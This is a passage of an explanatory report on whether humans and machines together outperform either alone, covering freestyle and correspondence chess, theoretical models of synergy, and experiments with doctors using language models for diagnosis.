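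When the engines disagreed with each other or with the players, the players decided. On move 23 against Dobrov, nearly every engine ranked a small pawn move highest. Stephen and Cramton moved their queen instead, because they thought Black's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, which would force him to misplace his queen first. Dobrov moved his queen, and they made the pawn move next. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black's position as slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine showed a forced win for White.

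The method could also fail. In the quarter-final, the pair learned who their opponent was only minutes before the start, so they could not prepare for his favourite opening. They spent a long time considering a pawn advance, could not decide whether it was sound, played something else and were soon close to losing. In the next game they had a good position but argued about how to continue, chose badly and lost their advantage.

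### Kasparov's formula

Kasparov drew a formula from the amateurs' victory that later writers applied to jobs of all kinds. "Weak human + machine + better process", he wrote, was superior to "a strong computer alone" and, more remarkably, to "a strong human + machine + inferior process". It makes three separate claims:

1. A weak player with an engine and a good process can beat a strong engine playing alone.
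2. The same team can beat a strong player who has an engine and a worse process.
3. The process, and not something else about the team, explains both results.

The 2005 tournament shows that the two kinds of victory are possible, but it is poor evidence that they are likely. ZackS finished three points ahead of the unaided Hydra, but Hydra was not the best unaided engine in the event, since Dieb Fritz scored 5 out of 8 on a much smaller machine. ZackS beat Dobrov by only one win in four games.

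The amateurs' later results were good but not exceptional. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists ZackS 33rd as of July 2007, with a freestyle rating of 2616 after 65 rated games. Rajlich's team was rated 2740, which would give it an expected score of 0.67 against ZackS. The other teams may have improved their methods by then, or the amateurs may have been somewhat lucky in 2005.

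ChessBase drew the opposite conclusion, that grandmasters made the best partners, from equally thin evidence. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players, but titled players may have been nearly as common in the whole field. Only about ten of the 43 entrants had come through the qualifying round, and most of the rest were titled players or leading computer teams.

Kasparov identified the better process by looking at who won. If winning is the only evidence that a process was better, no result could count against his formula. "Weak human" is also a little misleading for Stephen, who was weak at chess but very experienced with engines, having watched 10,000 of their games. To test the formula fairly, a researcher would have to measure players' skill with engines before the game and see whether it predicted the result.

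### Freestyle moves compared with engine moves

The 2013 University at Buffalo study *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, addressed the question about unaided engines by measuring the quality of moves. It compares 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines in the same years. A performance is a set of at least 100 moves by one entrant in an event or a set of games. About half of the engine performances came from computer championships and similar events, and half from CEGT, a series of long test matches between engines. Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse every position and then ranked the performances in two main ways.

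Move-matching is the percentage of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice. Average error is how much worse the chosen moves were than Stockfish's, in pawns per move. If Stockfish scores its own move at 0.60 and the player's at 0.45, the error is 0.15. Players make larger errors when one side is already ahead, so Regan also calculated a scaled version of the average error. He left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

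The two measures can rank players differently. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on nine moves out of ten and loses two pawns on the tenth, while a second player matches on five and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other five. The first player has the higher match rate, 90 per cent against 50, but also the larger average error, 0.20 pawns per move against 0.05.

The study found something similar. Freestyle entrants made up half the sample, so they would have taken about half of the top places if both groups had played equally well. Ranked by matching, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by average error, raw or scaled, they took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

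Regan attributes the weaker result on error to the CEGT engines, which did much better on that measure than the engines in other events. The CEGT engines also had three hours for their first 60 moves, while freestyle entrants at the usual rate had 75 minutes. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of having a person on the team with the effect of having less than half the time.

The matching result has its own bias, because a team that compares several engines and plays the move they agree on will tend to match yet another engine, whether or not the move is best. Regan had already dealt with a simpler version of this problem. His earlier study, from 2010, used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate moves, and many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka. Few teams can have been copying Stockfish, since only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed at the time of the tournaments.

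Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. When a team used its hour to find a better move than Stockfish could find, the move counted against the team on both measures. This would penalize successful human decisions to overrule the engines. Regan argues that the measures still track quality overall, as a net can compare the density of particles in two lakes even if most of them slip through the holes. That may be true of large differences, but the differences here were small.

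The freestyle sample also includes entrants who let an engine play alone, so the University at Buffalo study compares two kinds of event. Its results show that freestyle play was at least close to the standard of the best engine play of its day, but they cannot show how much of that standard came from people.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, come closer to testing the claim about process. They collected data from every official centaur and engine tournament held up to 2017, identified 112 participants in the international chess federation, and added those players' ordinary tournament games since 2000. In the engine tournaments, the engine chose every move, but a person had selected it, adjusted its settings and prepared its openings. The researchers then examined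 what predicted a win, a draw or a loss in each format.

The measure of skill with engines is a rating based on each player's earlier results in centaur or engine events, much as an Elo rating is based on earlier chess results. The table shows, in percentage points, how results changed with a chess rating about 183 points higher, and with one standard deviation more skill with engines (a typical difference between players on that measure).

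| | Conventional games | Centaur games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the move | person | person, with an engine | engine |
| Games analysed | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each side's moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Higher chess rating | wins up 22, losses down 16 | no effect on wins, losses down about 2 | no clear effect |
| More skill with engines | not measured | wins up 7.6 | losses down 8.4 |

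Players' own chess strength barely mattered once they had engines. In centaur games, where humans play with engine help, a higher chess rating still made losses slightly rarer, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large in the 499 games for which the researchers also knew the engines' ratings. Krakowski and colleagues say that engines made traditional chess skill obsolete, which slightly overstates these results.

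Skill with engines predicted results, but its effect was about a third as large as the effect of chess rating on wins in conventional games. Part of the reason is that 54 per cent of the games were drawn, so even a much better team would often draw. Serious mistakes were also only 0.16 times as frequent in centaur games as in conventional ones. The rise in draws partly reflects stronger engines as well as the format, because the engine tournaments took place only from 2014 to 2016, when engines were much stronger than in the first centaur events.

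The engine games are weak evidence. If 77 per cent of 122 games were draws, only about 28 had a winner. The effect of skill on losses was statistically significant in the full set but not in the 74 games with known engine ratings. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the two numbers the paper gives for the calculation do not multiply to 8.4.

Another weakness of a rating based on past results is that it reflects anything that makes an entrant consistently successful, including a faster computer or a better collection of openings as well as careful analysis. The researchers also measured how many different engines a player had used before, and found that using more engines was associated with fewer losses in centaur games too. The number of centaur games a player had played made no difference. Both findings fit the idea that knowing engines well matters more than practice in the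 format, though neither shows which habits helped. The researchers searched for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments but found none, perhaps because players kept their settings secret.

They also asked whether good chess players were worse at working with engines. They found no relationship in centaur games and a negative one in engine games, but the negative result came from only 84 games and fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The analysis compares each player with the same player at other times, so it tests whether someone's skill with engines falls as their chess improves and does not directly compare grandmasters with amateurs. The winners' backgrounds are more suggestive. Of the 20 tournament winners in the sample, the researchers traced 12, and ten of those had studied computing or data science and worked in such fields. Only six had an official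 chess rating, averaging 1,994, well below master level.

In 2005 the average chess rating in centaur games was 2,462, almost the same as in the conventional games of the same group, so strong players were not avoiding centaur games from the start. The averages diverged later, as one would expect if strong players found that their strength no longer gave them an advantage. The main findings also hold for the centaur games of 2005 to 2008 alone.

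The evidence supports a moderate version of Kasparov's formula. Among people who all have good engines, skill with engines predicts results better than skill at chess does. "Process" is a reasonable name for part of that skill, but nobody has isolated that part.

### A centaur against its own engine

In the centaur tournaments that Krakowski and colleagues studied, centaurs played other centaurs. A person can be better than other people at working with an engine and still add nothing to what the engine would do alone. Similarly, some drivers follow a navigation system better than others, even if the best result comes from never overruling it. Centaurs played unaided engines only in the freestyle tournaments, where the results changed from year to year.

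The second tournament, in 2006, gave each side only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. An entrant who let Rybka play alone won the main round with 7.5 out of 8, while most of the 30 titled players failed to qualify for the final. Nickel reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Rybka, again without human help, came third in the final. The organisers then returned to a slower time control so that people could play "a more constructive role". A person's usefulness thus depended partly on how much thinking time the rules allowed.

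In 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, running Rybka without human help, won the main round of the sixth tournament. It came sixth of ten in the final, with 4 points from 9. Its first-round loss in the final shows how a person could still beat a stronger calculator. The English entrant Nick Carlin, playing as Flyingfatman, steered the game into a sharp and fashionable opening, then played a fairly new move that was missing from Mission Control's stored openings. The machine kept replying quickly when the position required a long search. On move 24 Carlin made a bishop move that worked only because he could give up a rook for a knight six moves later, which was further ahead than the machine could see. Two moves after the bishop move, Mission Control searched for 11 minutes, found the sacrifice, and soon resigned.

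Centaurs took the first four places in the final, which Nickel's report presents as a success for them. But Dennis Breder, who came fourth, had used his own judgment in only two of his nine games and left the rest to an engine with a good set of openings. The freestyle rating list doesn't clearly favor centaurs either. Vvarkey, whose unaided engine had dominated the main round in 2006, was first with 2754. Rajlich's team was second and Mission Control fourth. The two engine entrants had played only 15 and 17 games, too few for Nickel to treat their ratings as settled.

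A proper test would have a team play its own engine on the same hardware, with the same openings and time. In the 2007 final, 62 per cent of games were draws. At that rate, the team would need about 75 games for its lead to reach twice the typical error from chance if the person added 50 rating points, and about 460 if the person added 20. The busiest entrant on Nickel's list had played 66 games in two years, none against its own engine, and the engines improved throughout.

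## What a person can add to a stronger machine

Nick Carlin beat Mission Control in 2007 by preparing a line that its search could not resolve in time. His win shows that a person can be right where a stronger machine is wrong. This can improve results over many games only if it happens often enough and people can tell when it is happening.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define the possible gains for yes-or-no questions. Let X be the true answer, and let H, A and F be the answers of the person, the machine and the team. The team achieves synergy if it is right more often than either member alone:

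Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X)

The second inequality by itself is augmentation, which means that the team does better than the person alone. With a machine stronger than the person, augmentation takes no skill, because the person can achieve it by copying every answer. The first inequality, which requires the team to do better than the machine, is harder to meet. The team's lead over the machine equals the share of questions on which the person corrects a machine error, minus the share on which the person replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

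### A 90 per cent machine and a 70 per cent person

Suppose a machine answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, the expected numbers are these:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The person or the machine is right on 97 questions, so a team that always chose the better answer would beat the machine by seven. But they disagree on 34 questions, and the person is right on only 7 of those, about one in five. If the team settles disagreements by tossing a coin, it scores 80. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that a coin toss always gives the average of the two accuracies, however the errors are related.

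The team therefore has to know when to overrule the machine. If a person corrects five of the seven errors and wrongly overrules two of the 27 correct answers, the team scores 93. If the person corrects all seven errors but wrongly overrules eight correct answers, the team scores 89, which is worse than the machine alone. To match the machine's score, a person has to be about four times as likely to overrule it when they are right as when they are wrong (27 divided by 7 is 3.9).

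People can improve on a stronger machine's answers if they know their own strengths. Suppose a person is weak overall but gets 95 per cent of opera questions right, while the machine gets 90 per cent right. In 100 opera questions, the person will be right and the machine wrong on 9.5, and the reverse will happen on 4.5. When only one of them is right, it will be the person about two times in three. As long as their errors are independent, the person should overrule the machine only on topics where the person is more accurate.

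Errors are often not independent. If the person's 30 mistakes include all ten of the machine's, the person can't correct any of them, but if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap, at least one of the two is right every time. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb. They may gain little from a second opinion, however carefully they weigh each other's confidence.

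Knowing how confident each member is doesn't guarantee a gain either, even when that confidence is accurate. Confidence is accurate if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two such confidence levels into one answer will sometimes do worse than the weaker member, unless it nearly always follows the same member. Such a rule can fail with the opera expert, who might be right on 95 questions out of 100 while the machine happens to be right on all of them, so that every disagreement is the expert's mistake.

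Peng and colleagues find one safer arrangement, in which one member steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors. A person who sees that a machine has dated a composer's last opera to before the composer's birth doesn't need to compare their own confidence with the machine's.

The ceiling of 97 also applies only if the team must pick one of the two answers it started with. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that when there are more than two options, a team that exchanges information may reach an answer neither member had proposed. Chess players do this when they see why an engine's plan fails and look for a third candidate move.

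### A simulated centaur

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) isolated the skill of knowing which team member to follow. In place of a person, they used Maia, a program that learned to imitate human players, in a version rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. The team played any move the two agreed on, and when they disagreed, a manager had to choose one of their two moves.

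The researchers tried three kinds of manager:

- The expert was a strong version of Stockfish, which scored both moves and took the one it rated higher.
- The trained manager was a neural network that started with no knowledge of chess. It saw the position but not the two moves. Whenever the members disagreed, the researchers played the game on twice, once from each move, and trained the network on the results.
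- The approximate oracle simulated the rest of the game after each move, using the opponent's actual program to supply the replies, and chose the move that turned out better. A manager in a real game could not do this.

The first test used a Leela network slightly weaker than Maia. The opponent was an older version of Stockfish with a very shallow search. The games started from 500 openings, each played from both sides. Scores are shares of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point.

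| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, choosing at random | between 0.35 and 0.40 |
| Team, expert with a shallow search | 0.48 |
| Team, expert at its best | 0.50 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team, approximate oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing well between the moves of two mediocre players was enough to raise the score against the same opponent from 0.40 to 0.54, a gain of about 100 rating points by the Elo formula.

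Greater expertise hardly helped the expert manager. At its deepest search, it would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but its team never scored above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the likely cause is the "curse of knowledge": the expert rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose Maia proposes a sacrifice that wins only if the next ten moves are exact. The expert approves because it would find those moves, but Maia and Leela then get the third one wrong.

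Anyone who owned such an expert would let it play alone instead of using the team. The team counts as synergistic only because the definition compares it with Maia and Leela, but not with the manager. The trained manager is better evidence that choosing is a separate skill, because it cannot play chess by itself.

The researchers then examined which squares the trained network gave most weight to. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to attacked pieces than to safe ones, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. It gave no special weight to the moves that Maia and Leela would propose. This suggests that it selected the member suited to the position without comparing the moves, though such weights are only indirect evidence of how a network reaches a decision.

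The manager chose Maia more often late in the game and when the opponent had few pieces or few legal moves, but no single feature explained much. A simple weighted sum of such features chose the same member every time, while a deep network that combined them in more complicated ways scored 0.47. So a manager could learn when to trust each member, but the researchers could not reduce what it had learned to a rule a person could follow.

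Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a manager needs some knowledge of the subject, though not more than the team members have, and that a person who knew no chess would probably fail as a centaur. Krakowski and colleagues found that a higher chess rating barely helped centaurs, which fits this conclusion because nearly all of those players already knew the game well. But no people took part in Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment, and a person could ask an engine for its reasons or test a line before choosing.

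### When the gap widens

Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the test with the same Maia and three successively stronger Leela networks, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone still scored about 0.5. The expert and the trained manager both improved on Leela when the gap in strength between Maia and Leela was smallest, the expert by more, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still produced a substantial gain in every team, though it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker member's value therefore lay in a few important decisions, which the other managers could not identify.

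This gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine's accuracy in the quiz rises from 90 to 99 per cent and the person's stays at 70, the person is right in only about one disagreement in 43. To break even, they would have to be 42 times as likely to overrule the machine when they are right as when they are wrong, instead of four times.

The oracle could look ahead to the end of the game and use the opponent's replies, which neither Maia nor Leela could do. Part of its gain comes from this foresight. It might have gained as much from choosing between two engines with different styles, neither of them human-like. The experiment didn't include such a team, so it doesn't show that the oracle gained because Maia's moves were human-like.

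A stronger machine may also discourage people from challenging it. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven medical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct fewer of an AI's errors because its advantage over them is large. A doctor who has been wrong in most recent disagreements with a program has good reason to defer to it, even in the rare case where the doctor is right. The same analysis found that synergy was still possible when people tended to accept wrong advice, as long as the person and the AI made different mistakes.

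### Winning a world title with two wins

In correspondence chess, players spend days on each move, working with very strong engines. Jon Edwards, an American player and chess author, won the 32nd world championship in a final that ran from 2020 to 2022. The 17 finalists played 136 games and drew 119 of them, according to Edwards (2023) in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*. The last-placed player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games.

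Edwards and three others tied, each with two wins and 14 draws. The tie-break gives players more credit for beating opponents who finish higher. All four had beaten the last-placed player, but the other opponent Edwards beat finished half a point above the others his three rivals beat, which gave him the title by 68.25 to 68. Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) adds that one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

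Edwards nevertheless argues that people still matter, and his best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that engines had rejected, even after days of analysis, because it appeared to lose a knight. But four moves later, White could sacrifice the bishop and win. Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice. When he entered the position after the sacrifice, the engine confirmed that White was winning. A player who only chose among the engine's top suggestions would have missed the bishop move. Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

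In the final, Edwards spent 119 moves trying to beat the Russian player Sergey Osipov. The engines gave the same score to more than ten moves at a time, even when he let them run for five days or longer. He made his own plan to force one of Black's pawns forward step by step and then attack on the other side of the board. The pawn advanced a second time on move 71, but forcing it forward again would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

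Edwards contributed ideas to the Osipov game, but the result is no evidence that they were better than any of the ten moves the engines rated equal. The wins he credits to human ideas come from games that began between 2014 and 2017, before engines based on neural networks became widely available. In the more pessimistic of his two articles, he writes that those engines changed everything, and that slow manoeuvring of the kind he tried against Osipov may be the main hope left.

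Later finals support the pessimistic view. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 after almost three years, with 126 of its 136 games drawn (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten counted as wins only because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players awarded those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The 34th final began with 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. By August 2026, 54 per cent of its games had finished, all of them in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

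Decisive games used to be common in correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Dronov won the 27th, which ended in 2014, with three wins and 13 draws, according to the standings of the *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) put the share of draws in top events at 80 to 90 per cent. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) put it at about 98 per cent in many tournaments.

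Better computers no longer seem to break the deadlock either. Edwards blamed Russia's poor result in a team championship mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful hardware. Yet three of the ten players who shared the next individual title were Russian.

### Two explanations for the draws

One explanation is that people now add nothing, and each game is in effect one engine against another. The other is that chess is a draw unless somebody makes a serious mistake, so a person's contribution may be real and still not show in the results. One player might always submit the engine's first choice, while another works for hours on every move and occasionally prevents a losing mistake. If their opponents make no serious mistakes, both will draw nearly all their games.

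These explanations cannot be distinguished by the draw rate, because a better player gains almost no scoring advantage when nearly every game is drawn. If 98 per cent of games are draws, a player who wins every decisive game scores only 51 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about seven Elo points. That player would need about 250 games to collect five wins, but a world championship finalist plays only 16.

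Organisers are trying to make differences in skill visible again. In September 2025 the Welsh federation began a test, described in ICCF's *WLS/UOTT1 S B, Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B*. It uses openings that favour one side, chosen by the organisers of a championship for engines. There are two sections of seven strong players, and each pair plays twice. A position close to lost leaves less room for error, so smaller differences in skill can decide the game.

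That November, Nickel organised another test, which keeps the usual starting position but does not score all draws equally. A win scores 5 points to 0. A draw scores 3 to 1 if one player ends with more material, with the 3 points going to that player, and 2 to 2 otherwise. This would separate players more often, but partly by giving them a new goal, since extra material in a drawn ending is worth nothing under the ordinary rules.

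In both events, people with engines play only each other. The results may show who uses engines best, but, like those of the centaur tournaments, they don't show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone.

Whichever explanation is right, a person can add little to an engine from the usual starting position. Suppose an engine playing alone would draw 98 of 100 games and lose two. A person who turned both losses into draws and made no other result worse would raise the score from 49 points to 50. Edwards and his rivals spend years on a final for a possible gain of about that size. The possible gain is larger wherever engines still make losing mistakes, so the unbalanced openings are the more informative of the two tests.

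### Programs that choose between engines

Part of a centaur's work was to decide which engine to trust when two of them disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a blog post from 2024, describes this as the centaur's main job and argues that a program now does it. Choosing between engines was a large part of Stephen and Cramton's method in 2005, but not all of it, since they sometimes played moves that nearly every engine ranked lower.

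Zahavy and colleagues describe the program in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They started from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and trained a team of up to ten players with different styles. Some of their methods select one player to follow in a given position. Others switch between players during a single search, selecting which one evaluates each position. The team played better than AlphaZero and did better on puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose that ordinary engines tend to misjudge.

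Beating AlphaZero does not quite demonstrate synergy, because AlphaZero was not necessarily the team's best member. When the researchers matched each of the team's players against AlphaZero from 74 openings, most were stronger than AlphaZero. Some of the team's advantage therefore came from having better players, and the rest came from choosing well among them.

A program can also learn from many games how to choose, much as Stephen and Cramton did. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained a manager this way, but only on one pair of players against one opponent. They leave open how a single manager could handle partners it had not trained with.

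## Experiments on human and AI teams at work

No centaur played a long match against its own engine, so chess can't show whether the person made the pair stronger. Researchers in other fields have often compared a team with its own AI, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews, classifying images and diagnosing patients. In a full experiment, some people work alone, others work with an AI system, and the researchers also score the AI alone. Many experiments omit the AI's own score, so they can show whether the team outperforms people alone (augmentation) but not whether it outperforms both people alone and the AI alone (synergy).

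### 106 experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that reported all three results. They found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 74 met their criteria. Those papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of a system or scored the work in several ways.

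One experiment might count correct answers and another might measure the error in a predicted price. To average such different results, the researchers converted each into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = J × (team's mean − comparison mean) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, and J, a number just below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose people working alone average 60 on a test, people working with an AI average 66.4, and the pooled standard deviation is 10. If we ignore J, g is 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team does better than about 74 per cent of people working alone.

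The researchers found an average of 0.64 when they compared teams with people alone. When they compared teams with whichever member did better alone, the average was −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. In the example, the AI alone would average 68.7 and the team would average 2.3 points less. On the measures used in these experiments, using the stronger member alone would usually have been better.

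This comparison is slightly biased against the teams. The researchers identified the stronger member from the same results, so a member that had good luck was more likely to be chosen. The bias should be small except where the two members were close in ability.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both when the people were better, with an average g of 0.46, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that varied the task but kept the design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. The last column below is a calculation of how often the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were independent.

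| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The bird team came close to the best result possible from choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. The hotel team would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the review, the person made the final decision, so the team depended on that person's judgment of when to trust the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at this judgment, but they did not test this directly. Another possible explanation is that people who are barely better than guessing, as with the hotel reviews, have little to add.

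The average also differed by type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so it does not establish synergy. There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of task differ. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide usefully, because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

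Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss. Researchers had put far more work into showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, and neither made a significant difference.

Results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result in any one workplace. Most of the AI systems were classifiers and similar tools that predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Teams might have been improving, or there might have been too few recent studies to tell.

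### The same comparison with generative AI

When the 2024 results came out, the researchers expected generative AI to suit teamwork better than earlier systems. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro argued that people can draft, edit and rework material with a generative system, whereas earlier systems mostly completed one specific task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the review for generative AI alone. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, and the researchers plan to keep the results up to date. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), so generative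 AI has not so far produced synergy on average.

The second result rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and they came from 54 of the 451 experiments. Nearly nine in ten experiments therefore could not show whether the person was improving on the AI. Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall drops from 0.35 to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. The confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap widely, so the results do not show that teams have got worse since 2023.

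Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better on both comparisons. This result supports the suggestion from 2024, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for new experiments. They tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. One earlier finding has already changed, with AI explanations now associated with larger gains over people alone.

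Using AI agents to read the papers introduces errors. A second AI system, from a different developer, rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples. The review also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it always lags behind the newest models.

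### Doctors who can consult a language model

Some of the most careful experiments on advice, where a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, have involved doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources.

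For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

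Every surviving record from the GPT-4 group showed that the physician had used the model. But the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 before testing it alone, while the physicians wrote theirs however they liked. Part of the gap may come from how the physicians asked for advice rather than how they weighed it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists poor prompting and physicians' attachment to their first impressions among the proposed explanations, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

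The scoring may also have helped GPT-4, because a language model can fill in every part of a form without getting tired or running out of time. A physician who left out the findings against a diagnosis got no points for them, even if the diagnosis was right.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how physicians consulted the model, using the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians pasted the whole case into the model, which produced its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and described where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw the model's assessment first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent initially and 82 per cent after revising their answers.

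The paper gives the model's score when working alone as 87 per cent in the results and 90 per cent in the abstract. Either way, the researchers found no significant difference between the model alone and the physicians using it. This is much better than the earlier trial's result, but it isn't evidence of synergy. The transcripts also suggest that the physicians' answers influenced the model's second opinions, even though the researchers had told it to assess each case before considering those answers. Such influence makes a second opinion less likely to correct the physician's errors.

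The newest of these trials, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), used harder cases and a stronger model. In it, 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, completed 556 assessments of complex cases. Those in the AI group gave their own answers, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

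| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The percentages measure different things, but the trials can be compared by the share of the AI's lead that doctors made up by using it. That share was about a ninth in the first trial. In the second it was between about half and four-fifths, depending on the order of work and on which score for the AI is right. In the kidney trial it was half.

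In the kidney trial, doctors started with a wrong answer on 178 occasions when GPT-5's suggestion was right. They corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 uncorrected. When doctors started with a correct answer and GPT-5's suggestion was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in only one of 69 cases. Rejecting good advice therefore left these doctors with far more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did. People can also accept bad advice too readily, particularly when they are used to a machine that is usually right.

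Before they saw the AI's suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right on 25.4 per cent of cases, well below the 37.2 per cent for doctors who worked without AI. Perhaps they put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise. Their improvement to 57.5 per cent after seeing the suggestion therefore overstates what the AI added, and comparing the two groups gives a better estimate.

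Other trials measured only augmentation, or report it most clearly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, researchers gave 92 physicians five cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a larger gain from a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians first took a course on using AI. Those with a model scored 71.4 per cent, and those without scored 42.6 per cent. The course may have helped, but showing how much would require comparing both groups with untrained physicians.

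### Better notes and much the same patients

In a clinic, somebody has to collect the patient history, examination findings and test results that written cases present in an orderly way. Two recent studies used language models in real clinics, and neither had a group in which the AI worked alone.

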